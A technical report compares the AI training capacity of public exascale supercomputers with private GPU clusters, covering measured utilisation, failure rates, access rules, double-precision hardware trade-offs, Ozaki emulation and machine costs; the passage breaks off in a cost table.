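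*ORBIT-2* (Wang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports a sustained 4.1 exaFLOP/s on Frontier with a 10-billion-weight model that adds local detail to coarse climate data. The run used 32,768 of the machine's 38,416 MI250X accelerators, which the paper counts as 65,536 GPUs because each accelerator contains two. Each accelerator averaged 125 teraFLOP/s, or 33 percent of its 16-bit peak.

A small model can leave most of such a machine's computing power unused. In an earlier test on half as many chips, Wang and colleagues sustained 1.8 exaFLOP/s with the 10-billion-weight model but only 0.36 exaFLOP/s with a 9.5-million-weight model, which was too small to keep the chips busy.

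Maps are also unusually easy to divide. AERIS splits the globe into windows and relates each point only to others in the same window, shifting the windows from layer to layer. ORBIT-2 cuts its maps into overlapping tiles that GPUs process independently. Many chips can therefore share one map while exchanging little data. A language model normally relates each word to all the earlier ones, so its text is harder to divide, and Aurora and Frontier would probably be somewhat slower at training one. *Democratizing AI* (2025) reports that FORGE, an older set of language models, reached 28 percent of peak on up to 2,048 of Frontier's GPUs.

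Neither of the two headline speeds comes from a training run that lasted months. At the measured rate, fully training the 40-billion-parameter weather model would take about 15 hours and 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

### Language models on Alps and Aurora

Apertus, an openly documented language model from Swiss universities, is a better test of whether a public machine can sustain a long training run. Its largest version has 70 billion weights. The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre trained it in 2025 on up to 4,096 of the 10,752 GH200 chips in the Alps supercomputer. JUPITER uses the same type of chip. The training data contained 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words).

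Coles, Schuppli and colleagues (2026), in *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps*, report 723 tokens per second per GPU. The model's technical report, *Apertus* (2025), puts the whole training at 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 4.5 × 10^11 per token. Together these give

723 × 4.5 × 10^11 ≈ 325 teraFLOP/s per GPU

This is 33 percent of the chip's 16-bit peak and totals 1.3 exaFLOP/s across 4,096 GPUs. At that speed the training would have taken 59 days. It took about three months because part of the run used only 2,048 GPUs and the early weeks had many faults.

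The language-model training runs on Aurora were much smaller. Vooturi and colleagues trained two models, with 1 and 7 billion weights, on 4 trillion tokens each, using 1,536 GPUs. The larger one is a "mixture of experts", a model that sends each token through only a few of its parts, so only 1.3 billion weights are active for each token. Training takes roughly six operations per active weight and token, so this model required about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, less than half a percent of the total for Apertus.

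They also tested a 220-billion-weight model on up to 6,144 GPUs, where it kept about 90 percent of the speed per GPU that it had on 192. Utilisation can be low even when a program scales this well. A program that uses 10 percent of each chip's peak on a small part of the machine and 9 percent on a large part also has a scaling efficiency of 90 percent.

### Communication, software and shared storage

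The evidence for JUPITER is indirect. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (Raffi, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of JUPITER, Alps, Finland's LUMI and Italy's Leonardo using a program that sends the same messages as real training but replaces the arithmetic with timed pauses. When a job used more than one node, communication often took 30 to 80 percent of the time. Its share was highest with plain data parallelism and stayed below 10 percent with the fully sharded form.

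These shares are probably too high for real training, because the pauses are based on chips computing as fast as their specifications allow. On one LUMI node, a real training program took about 2.5 times as long as the imitation. For example, if a step includes one second of communication, and its computing takes 2.5 seconds instead of one, the share of communication falls from 50 percent to 29 percent.

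On JUPITER, methods that included pipeline parallelism lost about a quarter of their efficiency as jobs grew. Jobs that stayed within a small part of the network did better than those spread across most of it. JUPITER and Alps reached similar throughput in these tests, so Apertus's speed per GPU on Alps gives a rough estimate for JUPITER. At that speed, the whole machine would sustain 7.6 exaFLOP/s, or 5.7 if scaling reduced efficiency by a quarter.

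Software has caused more trouble than the networks, especially on machines with AMD or Intel chips. *AERIS* includes a test on LUMI, which has the same accelerators as Frontier. The team could not overlap communication and computation there because the program hung or deadlocked, but it still reached 35 percent of peak on 4,032 accelerators. *Aurora-M* (2024), a language model trained on LUMI rather than the Aurora supercomputer, had to run without FlashAttention, a widely used fast routine that did not yet exist for AMD's chips. Its developers also stopped at 32 nodes because more nodes added too little speed.

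On Aurora, Vooturi and colleagues had to rewrite the expert layers of their models. This and a change to how they stored the training state sped up training by a factor of 1.35 to 1.71. They also found it faster to send every token to every chip in a group than to send each token only where it was needed, because Intel's communication library handled the first pattern better. *Structured Sparse Memory for Recurrent Reasoning* (2026) reports that training tests on 24 and 32 Aurora nodes, at most 0.3 percent of the machine, crashed every time with faults in the driver software that controls the GPUs.

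NVIDIA's chips did not spare the Swiss centre these problems. Coles and colleagues describe several:

- A bug in the Linux kernel, known and fixed since 2022 but still present in the version that Alps used, frequently crashed nodes during long jobs.
- A faulty compiler library made large jobs almost certain to fail at the start.
- The operating system filled GPU memory with copies of files and did not reliably clear them, so training ran out of memory.
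- Control messages got stuck behind other traffic on the network, which slowed large jobs until engineers changed their priority.

Some of the trouble came from sharing the machine with other users, whose jobs slowed the common file system. Apertus's training speed varied from run to run until the team moved its data to faster storage. Coles and colleagues contrast this with commercial clusters that do only AI work on identical hardware. Most of the fixes were permanent, so a second long run on Alps should lose less time than the first.

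### Private runs with the same figures

The newest private training run with full figures was for Beam, a language model that Reflection AI trained on 6,144 NVIDIA GB300 GPUs. Beam has 501 billion weights, of which 23.4 billion are active for each token, and was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, according to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Utilisation was 21 percent when the run went smoothly and averaged 18 percent over the steps that the chips carried out.

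Only 77 percent of the 21.9 days went into steps that contributed to the final model. The rest went to failures, restarts, repeated work and other uses of the cluster. Multiplying 18 percent of peak by 77 percent gives an overall yield of 14 percent of peak.

Beam's pretraining required about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, half as much as Apertus, so a public machine carried out a larger pretraining run than a well-equipped AI company did a year later. But Reflection AI then used about 10,500 GPUs for another four weeks of reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and learns from the results. That stage took more than twice as many GPU-days as pretraining.

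Fan and colleagues at NVIDIA reached 13.0 exaFLOP/s on 12,288 GB300s with a model of 2 trillion weights. This was a speed test, not a complete training run. Each GPU averaged 1,060 teraFLOP/s, mainly in 8-bit arithmetic. That is 24 percent of the 8-bit peak, assuming that peak is twice the 16-bit peak that Reflection AI uses.

The table puts the public and private results side by side. Utilisation is relative to the 16-bit peak, except for NVIDIA's test.

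| Run | Model size, billion weights | Accelerators | Sustained exaFLOP/s | TeraFLOP/s per accelerator | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AERIS, Aurora | 40 | 60,480 Max 1550 | 10.2 | 169 | 37% |
| ORBIT-2, Frontier | 10 | 32,768 MI250X | 4.1 | 125 | 33% |
| AERIS, LUMI | 26 | 4,032 MI250X | 0.54 | 133 | 35% |
| Apertus, Alps | 70 | 4,096 GH200 | 1.3 | 325 | 33% |
| Beam, private | 501 | 6,144 GB300 | 2.9 | 472 | 21% |
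| NVIDIA's test, private | 2,000 | 12,288 GB300 | 13.0 | 1,060 | 24% (8-bit) |

The table shows that public machines use enough of their capacity for their peak speeds to be meaningful for AI. It does not show that public laboratories are better at training, because both private models are mixtures of experts, which do less arithmetic for the data they move, and the GB300 is so fast that it is harder to keep busy. Older private chips did better on simpler models. *Democratizing AI* cites a test of NVIDIA's training software that reached 52 percent of peak on 3,072 A100s with a trillion-weight model.

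The column for speed per accelerator matters more. NVIDIA's test used 12,288 chips, a fifth as many as the run on Aurora, and was still faster, though it had the advantage of 8-bit arithmetic. NVIDIA's chips are equivalent to about 31,000 H100s, 2 percent of the estimate for Colossus 2.

Private clusters also lose time to failures. The best-known example is Meta's Llama 3, a model with 405 billion weights. According to *MoFa* (2025), its training on 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days, or one every three hours. Beam had to recover 103 times. The median recovery took under ten minutes, but the chips then needed about 50 more minutes to return to 95 percent of normal speed. Late in Beam's run, Reflection AI introduced fixes that raised the productive share of time from 73 to 92 percent.

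The usual protection is a checkpoint, a saved copy of the training state from which a run can resume. Saving too often wastes time, and saving too seldom means repeating more work after a failure. The Apertus team chose its interval with the Young–Daly formula:

best interval ≈ √(2 × time to save × average time between failures)

They saved every 250 steps, which at full speed on 4,096 GPUs and with the largest batches was about every 24 minutes.

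### A very large run on El Capitan

Leading companies rarely publish how much computation their models take. The example here assumes 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about 74 times the training of Apertus, in 16-bit arithmetic and at 40 percent utilisation. On all of El Capitan:

45.2 × 10^18 × 0.4 = 1.81 × 10^19 FLOP/s

(5 × 10^26) ÷ (1.81 × 10^19) = 2.77 × 10^7 seconds, or 320 days

Colossus 2, with 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, would need 9.9 days under the same assumptions. Forty percent is generous to El Capitan, since the training runs above on older AMD accelerators got 28 to 35 percent and the machine itself reached 37 on HPL-MxP. It is also generous to Colossus 2. The next table replaces the assumption with measured figures where they exist:

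| Machine | Basis for the speed | Days for 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | 40% utilisation | 320 |
| El Capitan | 33%, as in ORBIT-2 | 388 |
| Aurora | measured with AERIS | 567 |
| Frontier | measured with ORBIT-2 | 1,411 |
| Colossus 2 | 40% utilisation | 9.9 |
| Colossus 2 | 14%, Beam's overall yield | 28 |

Even in the comparison least favourable to it, the private cluster is 11 times as fast, taking 28 days to train the model while the public machine takes 320. If only a third of Colossus 2 were used, at 40 percent utilisation, training would take 30 days. Training in 8 bits could cut the time on both machines by up to half, so it would not change the ratio much.

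None of these times account for failures, except the one based on Beam's yield. If El Capitan's 46,080 chips failed as often as Llama 3's did, a run on the whole machine would stop every 66 minutes. With a recovery as slow as Beam's, it would spend most of its time returning to full speed. At the same failure rate, Colossus 2, with about 580,000 chips, would have a failure every five minutes. A run on either machine would be practical only if engineers could replace a failed node without stopping all the others.

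### Who gets time on the machines

El Capitan's purpose is to simulate nuclear weapons, so it could not spend 320 days training a language model. Outside scientists could use it briefly before the classified work began. *Using Exascale Computing to Explain the Delicate Balance of Nuclear Forces* (2025) describes a physics team that got six hours on the full machine, then moved to Tuolumne, a sister system for unclassified work. Six hours at 40 percent utilisation would provide 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP, about 6 percent of the compute used to train Apertus and less than a thousandth of that used in the very large run.

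Outside researchers compete for time on Frontier and Aurora through programmes such as the Department of Energy's INCITE. Europe has a similar system. *Training LLMs on HPC Systems* (2025) describes how OpenGPT-X, a German language-model project, applied every year for time on JUPITER's predecessor at Jülich and had to pass peer review each time. A team that needs the same machine for two years can't be sure in the first year that it will get time in the second.

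Centres also limit the size of single jobs. LUMI's standard queue allows each job up to 1,024 of the machine's 2,978 GPU nodes, and Hatanpää and colleagues had to shorten their pipeline to fit. Staff at the Swiss centre can move nodes from other users to AI work by changing labels in the management software. They made this exception for Apertus, a national project, as its release date approached.

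*Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on the model's next version, puts that project's total award at 9 million GPU-hours, including time for tests and failed attempts. This is about a tenth of what all the GH200s in Alps can provide in a year. If every hour had gone into training at Apertus's best speed, the award would have yielded 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, 2 percent of the very large run. The very large run would occupy the whole GH200 partition for four and a half years, and the rest of Switzerland's scientists would have to wait until it finished to use it.

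## Double precision and the design of scientific machines

Public laboratories choose chips that are fast in double precision (FP64) because most simulations need it. So far, this has reduced their AI speed less than one might expect. Frontier lost the most, while El Capitan's MI300A nearly matches an H100 in low precision even though its peak FP64 speed is 1.8 times as high. The loss is growing because NVIDIA and AMD now make AI chips with very little FP64 hardware. Software can imitate double precision on these chips, but it works well for only some scientific programs.

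### Why simulations need FP64

Start at 1 and add 0.001 a thousand times. The exact answer is 2, but a computer that rounds after every addition gets these results:

| Format | Result |
|---|---|
| FP64 | 1.99999999999989 |
| FP32 | 2.00005 |
| FP16 | 1.977 |
| BF16 | 1 |

In BF16 the next number above 1 is about 1.008, so 1.001 rounds back to 1 at each of the thousand steps. In FP16 the next number is about 1.00098, so each addition raises the total, but by slightly too little.

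A simulation similarly calculates the state of the air, or of an exploding weapon, at one moment and uses the result to calculate the next, often for many thousands of steps. Each step adds small changes to large numbers, and any rounding error carries over into the next step.

Subtracting nearly equal numbers also causes errors at low precision. Suppose the air pressure is 100,000 pascals at one point and 100,050 at the next. The wind depends on the difference, but BF16 numbers of this size are 512 apart, so both pressures round to 99,840 and the computed difference is zero.

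Most simulations in molecular dynamics, mechanics and fluid dynamics depend on double precision (FP64), according to *Hardware Trends Impacting Floating-Point Computations In Scientific Applications* (Dongarra, Gunnels and colleagues, 2024). In a forum post, *The AI era is pulling FP64 hardware away from scientific HPC*, a fluid-dynamics researcher explains that flow simulations need this precision because the physical scales in a flow span many orders of magnitude.

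### Why AI training tolerates less

Lost additions would ruin training as well. A weight of 1 that received a thousand updates of 0.001 would never change in BF16. Developers therefore keep a second copy of each weight in FP32, add the updates to that copy, and round it to BF16 for the next step's multiplications. After the thousand updates, the FP32 copy would be 2.00005, which rounds to 2. For a similar reason, the chip's matrix units multiply 16-bit numbers but add up the products in 32 bits.

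Very small gradients need a different remedy. FP16 rounds a gradient of 10^-8 to zero. If the program first multiplies the model's error by 1,024, every gradient grows by the same factor, and this one becomes about 10^-5, which FP16 can store. The program then divides the gradient by 1,024 in FP32 before it updates the weight.

The remaining rounding errors do little harm because the gradient is only an estimate from a random batch of examples. Rounding to BF16 changes a number by at most 0.4 percent, which is usually small compared with how much the gradient varies between batches. Training also has a target, which a simulation lacks, and it corrects some of its own errors because each new gradient is computed from the current weights, rounding errors included.

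### What FP64 costs on a chip

An FP64 number has 53 significant bits and a BF16 number has 8. As a rule, a multiplier's area grows with the square of the number of significant bits, so an FP64 multiplier takes up about (53 ÷ 8)² ≈ 44 times as much space as a BF16 multiplier. The difference in total chip area is smaller, because a chip also needs adders, wiring and memory, which grow more slowly.

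FP64 also takes more energy. Dongarra and colleagues compared two ways of solving the same large system of equations on NVIDIA's H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. A solver that used only FP64 achieved 42.6 teraFLOP/s and 78 gigaFLOP/s per watt. One that did most of the calculation in FP16 and then refined the answer, much as HPL-MxP does, achieved 124.2 teraFLOP/s and 529 gigaFLOP/s per watt, so it used about a seventh of the energy.

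Chip designers have made very different choices about how much FP64 performance to provide. The table gives dense peaks in teraFLOP/s, using each chip's fastest FP64 units. The B200 figures come from Dongarra and colleagues and from *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems* (2026), by AMD's Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues. The B300 figures come from Matsuoka's *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026), with the 16-bit rate taken as half the 8-bit rate. NVIDIA and AMD list the figures for Rubin and the MI455X.

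| Chip | FP64 | 16-bit | 8-bit | 16-bit ÷ FP64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI250X (Frontier) | 96 | 383 | 383 (integers) | 4 |
| AMD MI300A (El Capitan) | 123 | 981 | 1,961 | 8 |
| Intel Max 1550 (Aurora), maximum clock | 52 | 839 | 1,678 (integers) | 16 |
| NVIDIA H100 (JUPITER, Colossus 1) | 67 | 989 | 1,979 | 15 |
| NVIDIA B200 | 40 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 56 |
| NVIDIA B300 | 1.2 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 2,100 |
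| NVIDIA Rubin | 33 | 4,000 | 17,500 | 120 |
| AMD MI455X | 5 | 5,000 | 20,100 | 1,000 |

The ratio in the last column was 16 for NVIDIA's V100 and A100, and it hardly changed between the V100 in 2017 and the H100. It changed much more with the B200, and NVIDIA nearly eliminated FP64 capability in the B300. The B300 has the same basic design as the B200, but Matsuoka explains that NVIDIA rebalanced its matrix units towards FP4. The FP8 peak rose by only 11 percent, and the 8-bit integer rate fell from 4,500 trillion operations per second to 330 trillion.

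Rubin brings native FP64 performance most of the way back to the B200's level. Its 8-bit peak is more than four times its 16-bit peak, so one Rubin GPU counts as 4.0 H100s when compared by 16-bit peak and 8.8 when compared by 8-bit peak.

AMD is splitting its range into chips for AI and chips for laboratories. It puts 72 of the AI chip, the MI455X, in a rack called Helios. The laboratory chip, the MI430X, is planned for 2027, with a projected 288 teraFLOP/s in FP64. AMD expects it to be used in Oak Ridge's next machine, Discovery, and in two European machines, Alice Recoque and Herder.

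### Whether FP64 holds the public machines back

Among the machines with accelerators, Frontier is the clearest example of a design that favors double precision. Its MI250X devotes far more of its capacity to FP64 than NVIDIA's chips of the time did. The MI250X still has a higher 16-bit peak than the A100, 383 teraFLOP/s against 312, but it consists of two GPUs, each about 40 percent slower than an A100 at 16-bit. The H100 arrived too late for Frontier. With an H100 in place of each MI250X, Frontier's 16-bit peak would be 2.6 times as high, still less than 3 percent of the estimate for Colossus 2.

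The other three machines with accelerators fit the claim poorly. JUPITER uses the same GPU that companies bought for their own clusters. El Capitan's chip matches the H100's speed at both 16 and 8 bits, and Aurora's has about the same ratio of 16-bit to FP64 speed as the H100. LineShine does fit the claim, because its processors have no 8-bit hardware.

The trade-off looks much worse for the next machines. AMD's MI430X and MI455X belong to the same generation, and each has 432 gigabytes of memory with a bandwidth of 23.3 terabytes per second. The MI430X has 58 times the FP64 peak of the MI455X, but only 9.2 petaFLOP/s in FP4, compared with 40.3 for the MI455X. A laboratory that picks the MI430X therefore gives up more than three-quarters of the FP4 speed. AMD's figures for the MI430X are projections, so the exact ratio may change before the chip goes on sale.

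### Four chips in a node, 72 in a rack

Public machines also differ from new AI clusters in how their chips connect. A node in El Capitan or JUPITER has four accelerators, and one in Aurora has six. NVIDIA's current systems connect 72 GPUs in a rack through NVLink, a network much faster than the one between racks. *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) compares the speeds for two generations. In the table they stand next to El Capitan's, with the time each link needs to send 20 gigabytes, the 16-bit corrections for a model with 10 billion weights:

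| Link | Gigabytes per second per chip, one way | Seconds for 20 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| El Capitan, between nodes | 25 | 0.8 |
| GB300, between racks | 100 | 0.2 |
| GB300, within a rack | 900 | 0.02 |
| Rubin, between racks | 200 | 0.1 |
| Rubin, within a rack | 1,800 | 0.01 |

The figures within a rack are half of what vendors advertise, because vendors add up the traffic in both directions.

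Fast links matter most for tensor parallelism and for mixture-of-experts models. Communication between the experts takes a lot of bandwidth, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES*. On El Capitan, a group of more than four chips has to use the slower network. Memory also limits the size of the model that a group of linked chips can hold. At 16 bytes per weight, the four GPUs in a JUPITER node can hold the training state of a model with 24 billion weights, while a Rubin rack, with 20.7 terabytes of memory, has room for 1.3 trillion weights.

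Many simulations do not need such links. Suppose each chip handles a cube of air with 1,000 grid points on a side, and each point affects only its neighbours. The chip calculates a billion points but needs to exchange only the 6 million on the cube's surface, or 0.6 percent.

Still, age explains more of the difference than scientific purpose does. Private clusters of JUPITER's generation also had small groups. Microsoft's Eagle, for example, has eight H100s per server. Racks of 72 GPUs came with NVIDIA's next generation of chips. The networks between groups also differ less than their bandwidths suggest, because faster chips produce more data. A GB300 GPU has four times the network bandwidth of an MI300A but about 2.5 times its 16-bit speed, so its bandwidth per operation is only about 1.6 times as high.

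El Capitan's MI300A chips have faster memory relative to their peak 16-bit computing speed than NVIDIA's H200 or B200. To reach that peak, an MI300A must do 185 operations per byte it reads, compared with 206 for an H200 and 281 for a B200, so both NVIDIA chips need to reuse their data more.

Data volume is unlikely to make storage a bottleneck for language models either. At full speed, the Apertus run on Alps processed about 3 million tokens per second. At four bytes per token, that is 12 megabytes per second, roughly what a home internet connection can carry. Checkpoints required more, about 0.6 gigabytes per second on average, because the run saved 840 gigabytes (12 bytes for each of 70 billion weights) every 24 minutes. The storage delays on Alps came from sharing the file system with other users.

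### The Ozaki scheme

If low-precision units could do double-precision work, laboratories could buy AI chips and lose nothing. The main technique for this is the Ozaki scheme, which breaks one precise matrix multiplication into many coarse ones. It resembles long multiplication. Suppose a machine can multiply only two-digit numbers and has to calculate 4,321 × 8,765. It splits the numbers into 43 and 21, and 87 and 65, and does four small multiplications:

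43 × 87 = 3,741, worth 37,410,000

43 × 65 + 21 × 87 = 4,622, worth 462,200

21 × 65 = 1,365

The total, 37,873,565, is exact. Leaving out the last product would change it by only 0.004 percent.

Abdelfattah, Dongarra and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Floating-Point Matrix Multiplication Computed via Integer Arithmetic*, describe the version for 8-bit integers. To multiply matrices *A* and *B*, the program takes these steps:

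1. Give all numbers in a row of *A* the same power of two as a scale factor, and do the same for each column of *B*.
2. Cut the scaled numbers into slices of 7 bits, which fit into 8-bit integers with a sign.
3. Multiply the slices of *A* by the slices of *B* on the chip's integer matrix units. The results go into 32-bit integers, so there is no rounding.
4. Scale the partial results and add them up in FP64.

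With *s* slices per matrix there are *s*² pairs, but the program can skip those too small to matter, which leaves *s*(*s* + 1) ÷ 2. Seven slices require 28 multiplications, and eight require 36. Emulation therefore saves time only on a chip whose integer units are far more than 28 times as fast as its FP64 units. Abdelfattah and colleagues found that emulation with seven slices was slower than native FP64 on the H100, where the ratio is about 30. On the B200, where the ratio is 112.5, emulation was faster, with similar accuracy. With three slices, emulation on the B200 was 7.6 times as fast as native FP64, but the error was about a billion times as large.

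A newer version, Ozaki-II, needs fewer multiplications because it works with remainders. For example, it can multiply 8 by 9 using their remainders after division by 3, 5 and 7. These are 2, 3 and 1 for 8, and 0, 4 and 2 for 9. Multiplying each pair and taking the remainder again gives 0, 2 and 2. The only number below 105 (3 × 5 × 7) with these remainders is 72. The program needs one small multiplication per divisor. According to Świrydowicz and colleagues, FP64 accuracy takes 15 or 16 divisors, so the method needs about half as many matrix multiplications as the older version.

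### How fast emulation is

Świrydowicz and colleagues timed Ozaki-II on three current chips. These are the speeds in teraFLOP/s for multiplying square matrices with 32,768 rows. The numbers of divisors, 16 for integers and 12 for FP8, are those that reach FP64 accuracy in their basic tests:

| Chip | Native FP64 | Emulation with 8-bit integers | Emulation with FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI355X | 66 | 134 | – |
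| NVIDIA B200 | 36 | 127 | 67 |
| NVIDIA GB300 | 1.1 | 9.1 | 74 |

Emulation speeds up the GB300 (which contains B300 GPUs) by a factor of 67, mostly because its native FP64 speed is so low. Its emulated speed of 74 teraFLOP/s only slightly exceeds the native FP64 peak of an H100. The result also depends on a version of Ozaki-II for FP8, which Uchino, Ozaki and Imamura (2026) developed in *Double-Precision Matrix Multiplication Emulation via Ozaki-II Scheme with FP8 Quantization*. This version takes about three multiplications per divisor, or 37 for twelve divisors. Dividing the B300's FP8 peak by 37 gives Matsuoka's theoretical ceiling of 135 teraFLOP/s, of which the test reached 55 percent.

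Emulation speeds up small matrix calculations less, or slows them down. With 1,024 rows, the B200 reached 27 teraFLOP/s natively but at most 9 with emulation, because splitting the inputs and reassembling the result took much of the time. Emulation also loses more speed when the matrix size does not fit the hardware's blocks. On the MI355X, going from 4,096 rows to 4,097 lowered native speed by less than 5 percent, but emulated speed by more than 25 percent in some cases.

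The method also needs a lot of memory. Two matrices with 40,960 rows and their product occupy 37.5 gigabytes. Emulation with 16 divisors needs another 83 gigabytes, and the B200 ran out of memory at this size.

A whole program speeds up less than its matrix multiplications do. In preliminary tests, Dongarra and colleagues ran HPL on a B200 using emulation with seven slices and got 68.4 teraFLOP/s, compared with 34.5 without emulation, and 1.7 times as much work per watt. HPL is close to an ideal case because it uses large matrix multiplications. The emulated result would not count for the TOP500.

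### How accurate it is

The weak point is the shared scale factor. If one number in a row is enormous, the small ones lose digits, just as they would in a table that rounds everything to the nearest million. Abdelfattah and colleagues show this with two short lists:

(2^-φ *x*, 1) and (2^φ *y*, 1)

Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives *xy* + 1, whatever φ is. The tiny first number in one list is multiplied by a huge number in the other, so its digits affect the result. About seven slices are enough when φ = 0, but the program needs more than 20 when φ = 100. Twenty slices require 210 multiplications, which would make emulation slower than native FP64 even on a B200.

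The number of slices needed also depends on the program. Abdelfattah and colleagues tested three standard matrix routines, including one that finds eigenvalues, and needed eight slices for acceptable accuracy, although seven had been enough for multiplication alone. They also report that current versions mishandle infinities and the "not a number" code that marks an invalid result, and they conclude that the scheme "cannot be considered a full replacement" for FP64. Dongarra co-wrote both this paper and the more favourable one with NVIDIA, in which he and his co-authors predict a key role for emulation.

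Świrydowicz and colleagues found the same weakness in Ozaki-II. They multiplied the columns of one matrix by random powers of two and divided the matching rows of the other by the same powers, which should leave the product unchanged. Native FP64 passed this test, but emulation lost accuracy even with modest factors, and with factors up to about 2^34 the overall size of the result was visibly wrong. Emulation did well on evenly scaled matrices, where it gave identical bits on all three chips, while native FP64 results varied slightly between chips.

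NVIDIA's answer is to measure the problem before each multiplication. *Guaranteed DGEMM Accuracy While Using Reduced Precision Tensor Cores* (2025) introduced a quantity called the exponent span capacity. Apart from rounding, it is

extra bits = log₂(largest entry of *x* × largest entry of *y* ÷ largest product of matching entries)

For the two short lists with φ = 100 and *x* = *y* = 1, this gives 100 extra bits. With FP64's 53 bits, the total is 153. Holding them takes 22 slices of 7 bits, which agrees with the experiment.

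Brower, Caday and Gunnels (2026), in *Providing Accuracy Guarantees for the Fixed-Point Emulation of Matrix Multiplication*, prove that using 53 bits plus a tighter version of this quantity and a small constant keeps the worst-case error within the usual FP64 limit. Their software earned the top grade on a standard rescaling test at every size and range they tried on a B200, though it switches to native FP64 for the widest ranges.

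This answers most of the accuracy objection, but it can make programs run longer. The B200 has usable FP64 units to fall back on, but a program that had to switch to them on a B300 would slow from about 74 teraFLOP/s to 1.1.

### Work that is not matrix multiplication

A larger objection is that most scientific programs spend little time multiplying big matrices. Świrydowicz and colleagues measured 47 workloads from eleven scientific applications and benchmarks, including reactor physics, molecular dynamics and heat flow. In ten of the eleven, FP64 matrix multiplication was not the dominant task. They estimate that emulation suits less than 10 percent of scientific computing. The percentage is uncertain because they chose the sample and all work for AMD, which will soon sell a chip with strong FP64. But their criticism also applies to AMD's own MI455X.

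If FP64 units are slow enough, they can limit even calculations that would otherwise be limited by memory speed. Defenders of AI chips reply that slow FP64 units hardly matter because memory speed limits most of this other work, but Matsuoka gives the example of a calculation that updates each point of a grid from its six neighbours and does about half an operation per byte. The B300 can read 8 terabytes per second, enough for 4 teraFLOP/s, but its FP64 units can't compute that fast.

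The same reasoning gives an upper limit for any chip, which is the smaller of its FP64 peak and its memory speed times the operations per byte. The table uses general-purpose FP64 rates in teraFLOP/s:

| Chip | FP64 peak | Memory, terabytes per second | Limit at 0.5 operations per byte | Limit at 3 operations per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 33.5 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 14.4 |
| B300 | 1.2 | 8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
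| Rubin | 33 | 22 | 11 | 33 |
| MI455X | 5 | 23.3 | 5 | 5 |
| MI430X | 288 | 23.3 | 11.7 | 69.9 |

Świrydowicz and colleagues calculate that about 50 of the 131 program parts they measured would run into the FP64 limit on Rubin, and about 100 on the MI455X. Those parts wouldn't necessarily run slower than on older chips. Rubin is faster than the H200 on both kinds of work in the table because its memory is much faster. The MI455X is faster than the H200 on the first kind and slower on the second. Only the B300 is slower on both, so a laboratory that bought Rubin would give up much less than one that bought B300s.

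Matsuoka, who directs Japan's RIKEN Center for Computational Science, makes the strongest case for doing without FP64 hardware. He argues that a chip's low-precision units are idle while it waits for memory, so they could emulate FP64 in almost no extra time if the intermediate results stayed on the chip. The argument is based on a model of what the hardware could do, and he has not yet published measurements to test it. An NVIDIA review showed that an earlier version left out the work of splitting the inputs.

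With that overhead included, Matsuoka concedes several exceptions. Native FP64 is still better for now at multiplying a matrix of mostly zeros by a list of numbers, the main task in HPCG. Three-dimensional Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves and are common in physics, would take five to seven times as long as moving their data to and from memory, though still less time than on the B300's own FP64 units.

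Laboratories can already test emulation on their own programs. NVIDIA added it to cuBLAS, its standard library for matrix arithmetic, in October 2025, and Bayraktar (2025), presenting the plans for NVIDIA, said users would have to switch it on. Argonne National Laboratory's *Evaluating FP64 and FP32 Emulation* describes a project to find out when emulation is safe. It cites speedups of up to 13.2 times for matrix multiplication, but also "hidden" costs that depend on the data. The US Department of Energy is keeping both options open. According to Matsuoka, its Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI in science, names Ozaki emulation as the fallback for precise simulations on AI chips, while Oak Ridge plans to install the MI430X.

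## Budgets, contracts and power, and what each adds to the gap

El Capitan, Frontier, Aurora and JUPITER together cost about $2.3 billion. By March 2025 the hardware in Colossus 1 alone had cost an estimated $7 billion. Most of the gap in AI computing power comes from this difference in spending, since El Capitan delivered more low-precision speed per dollar than Colossus did. Timing also widens the gap, because the American machines took three to nine years from first contract to exascale, while SpaceXAI filled its first site in Memphis in ten months.

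### What the prices include

*High-Performance Computing* (2021), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), gives the fullest account of El Capitan's price. Livermore signed two contracts with the manufacturer, Cray, one for development, capped at $105 million, and one for the machine, capped at $523 million. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which owns El Capitan, expected to spend about $559 million on the two contracts. Its budget request put the programme's cost at $600 million, excluding site preparation. The contract for the machine also covers test systems and maintenance, according to the company filing that GeekWire reproduces.

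Cray's *Form 8-K* (2019), a filing to the US financial regulator, similarly splits Frontier's price into about $102 million for development and $548 million for the machine, test systems and services. The final machine accounts for $479 million of the total.

Aurora's contract with Intel was worth more than $500 million, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *U.S. Department of Energy and Intel to deliver first exascale supercomputer*. The Next Platform reported that over $100 million of that was for Cray's network, cabinets and software. Intel later wrote off $300 million, so the contract price probably understates what the machine cost to build.

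JUPITER's €500 million budget covers the machine and an expected six years of operation, according to Forschungszentrum Jülich's *Europe’s Exascale Supercomputer in Its Starting Blocks*. EuroHPC JU (2023) put the purchase, installation and maintenance at €273 million. This leaves €227 million, or about €38 million a year, for everything else.

For private sites there are only estimates. Pilz and colleagues put the hardware in Colossus 1 at $7 billion. Epoch AI estimates $10.5 billion for the whole site at about the same time, including buildings, electrical equipment, labour and land. Its methodology assumes $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $26 billion is for servers and networks. For the 278 megawatts that Colossus 1 then had:

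0.278 × $26 billion ≈ $7.2 billion for hardware

0.278 × $38 billion ≈ $10.6 billion for the whole site

The two hardware estimates agree, but they are not fully independent, because researchers from Epoch AI worked on both.

| Machine or site | Price | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | $600 million | development, test systems, machine, services |
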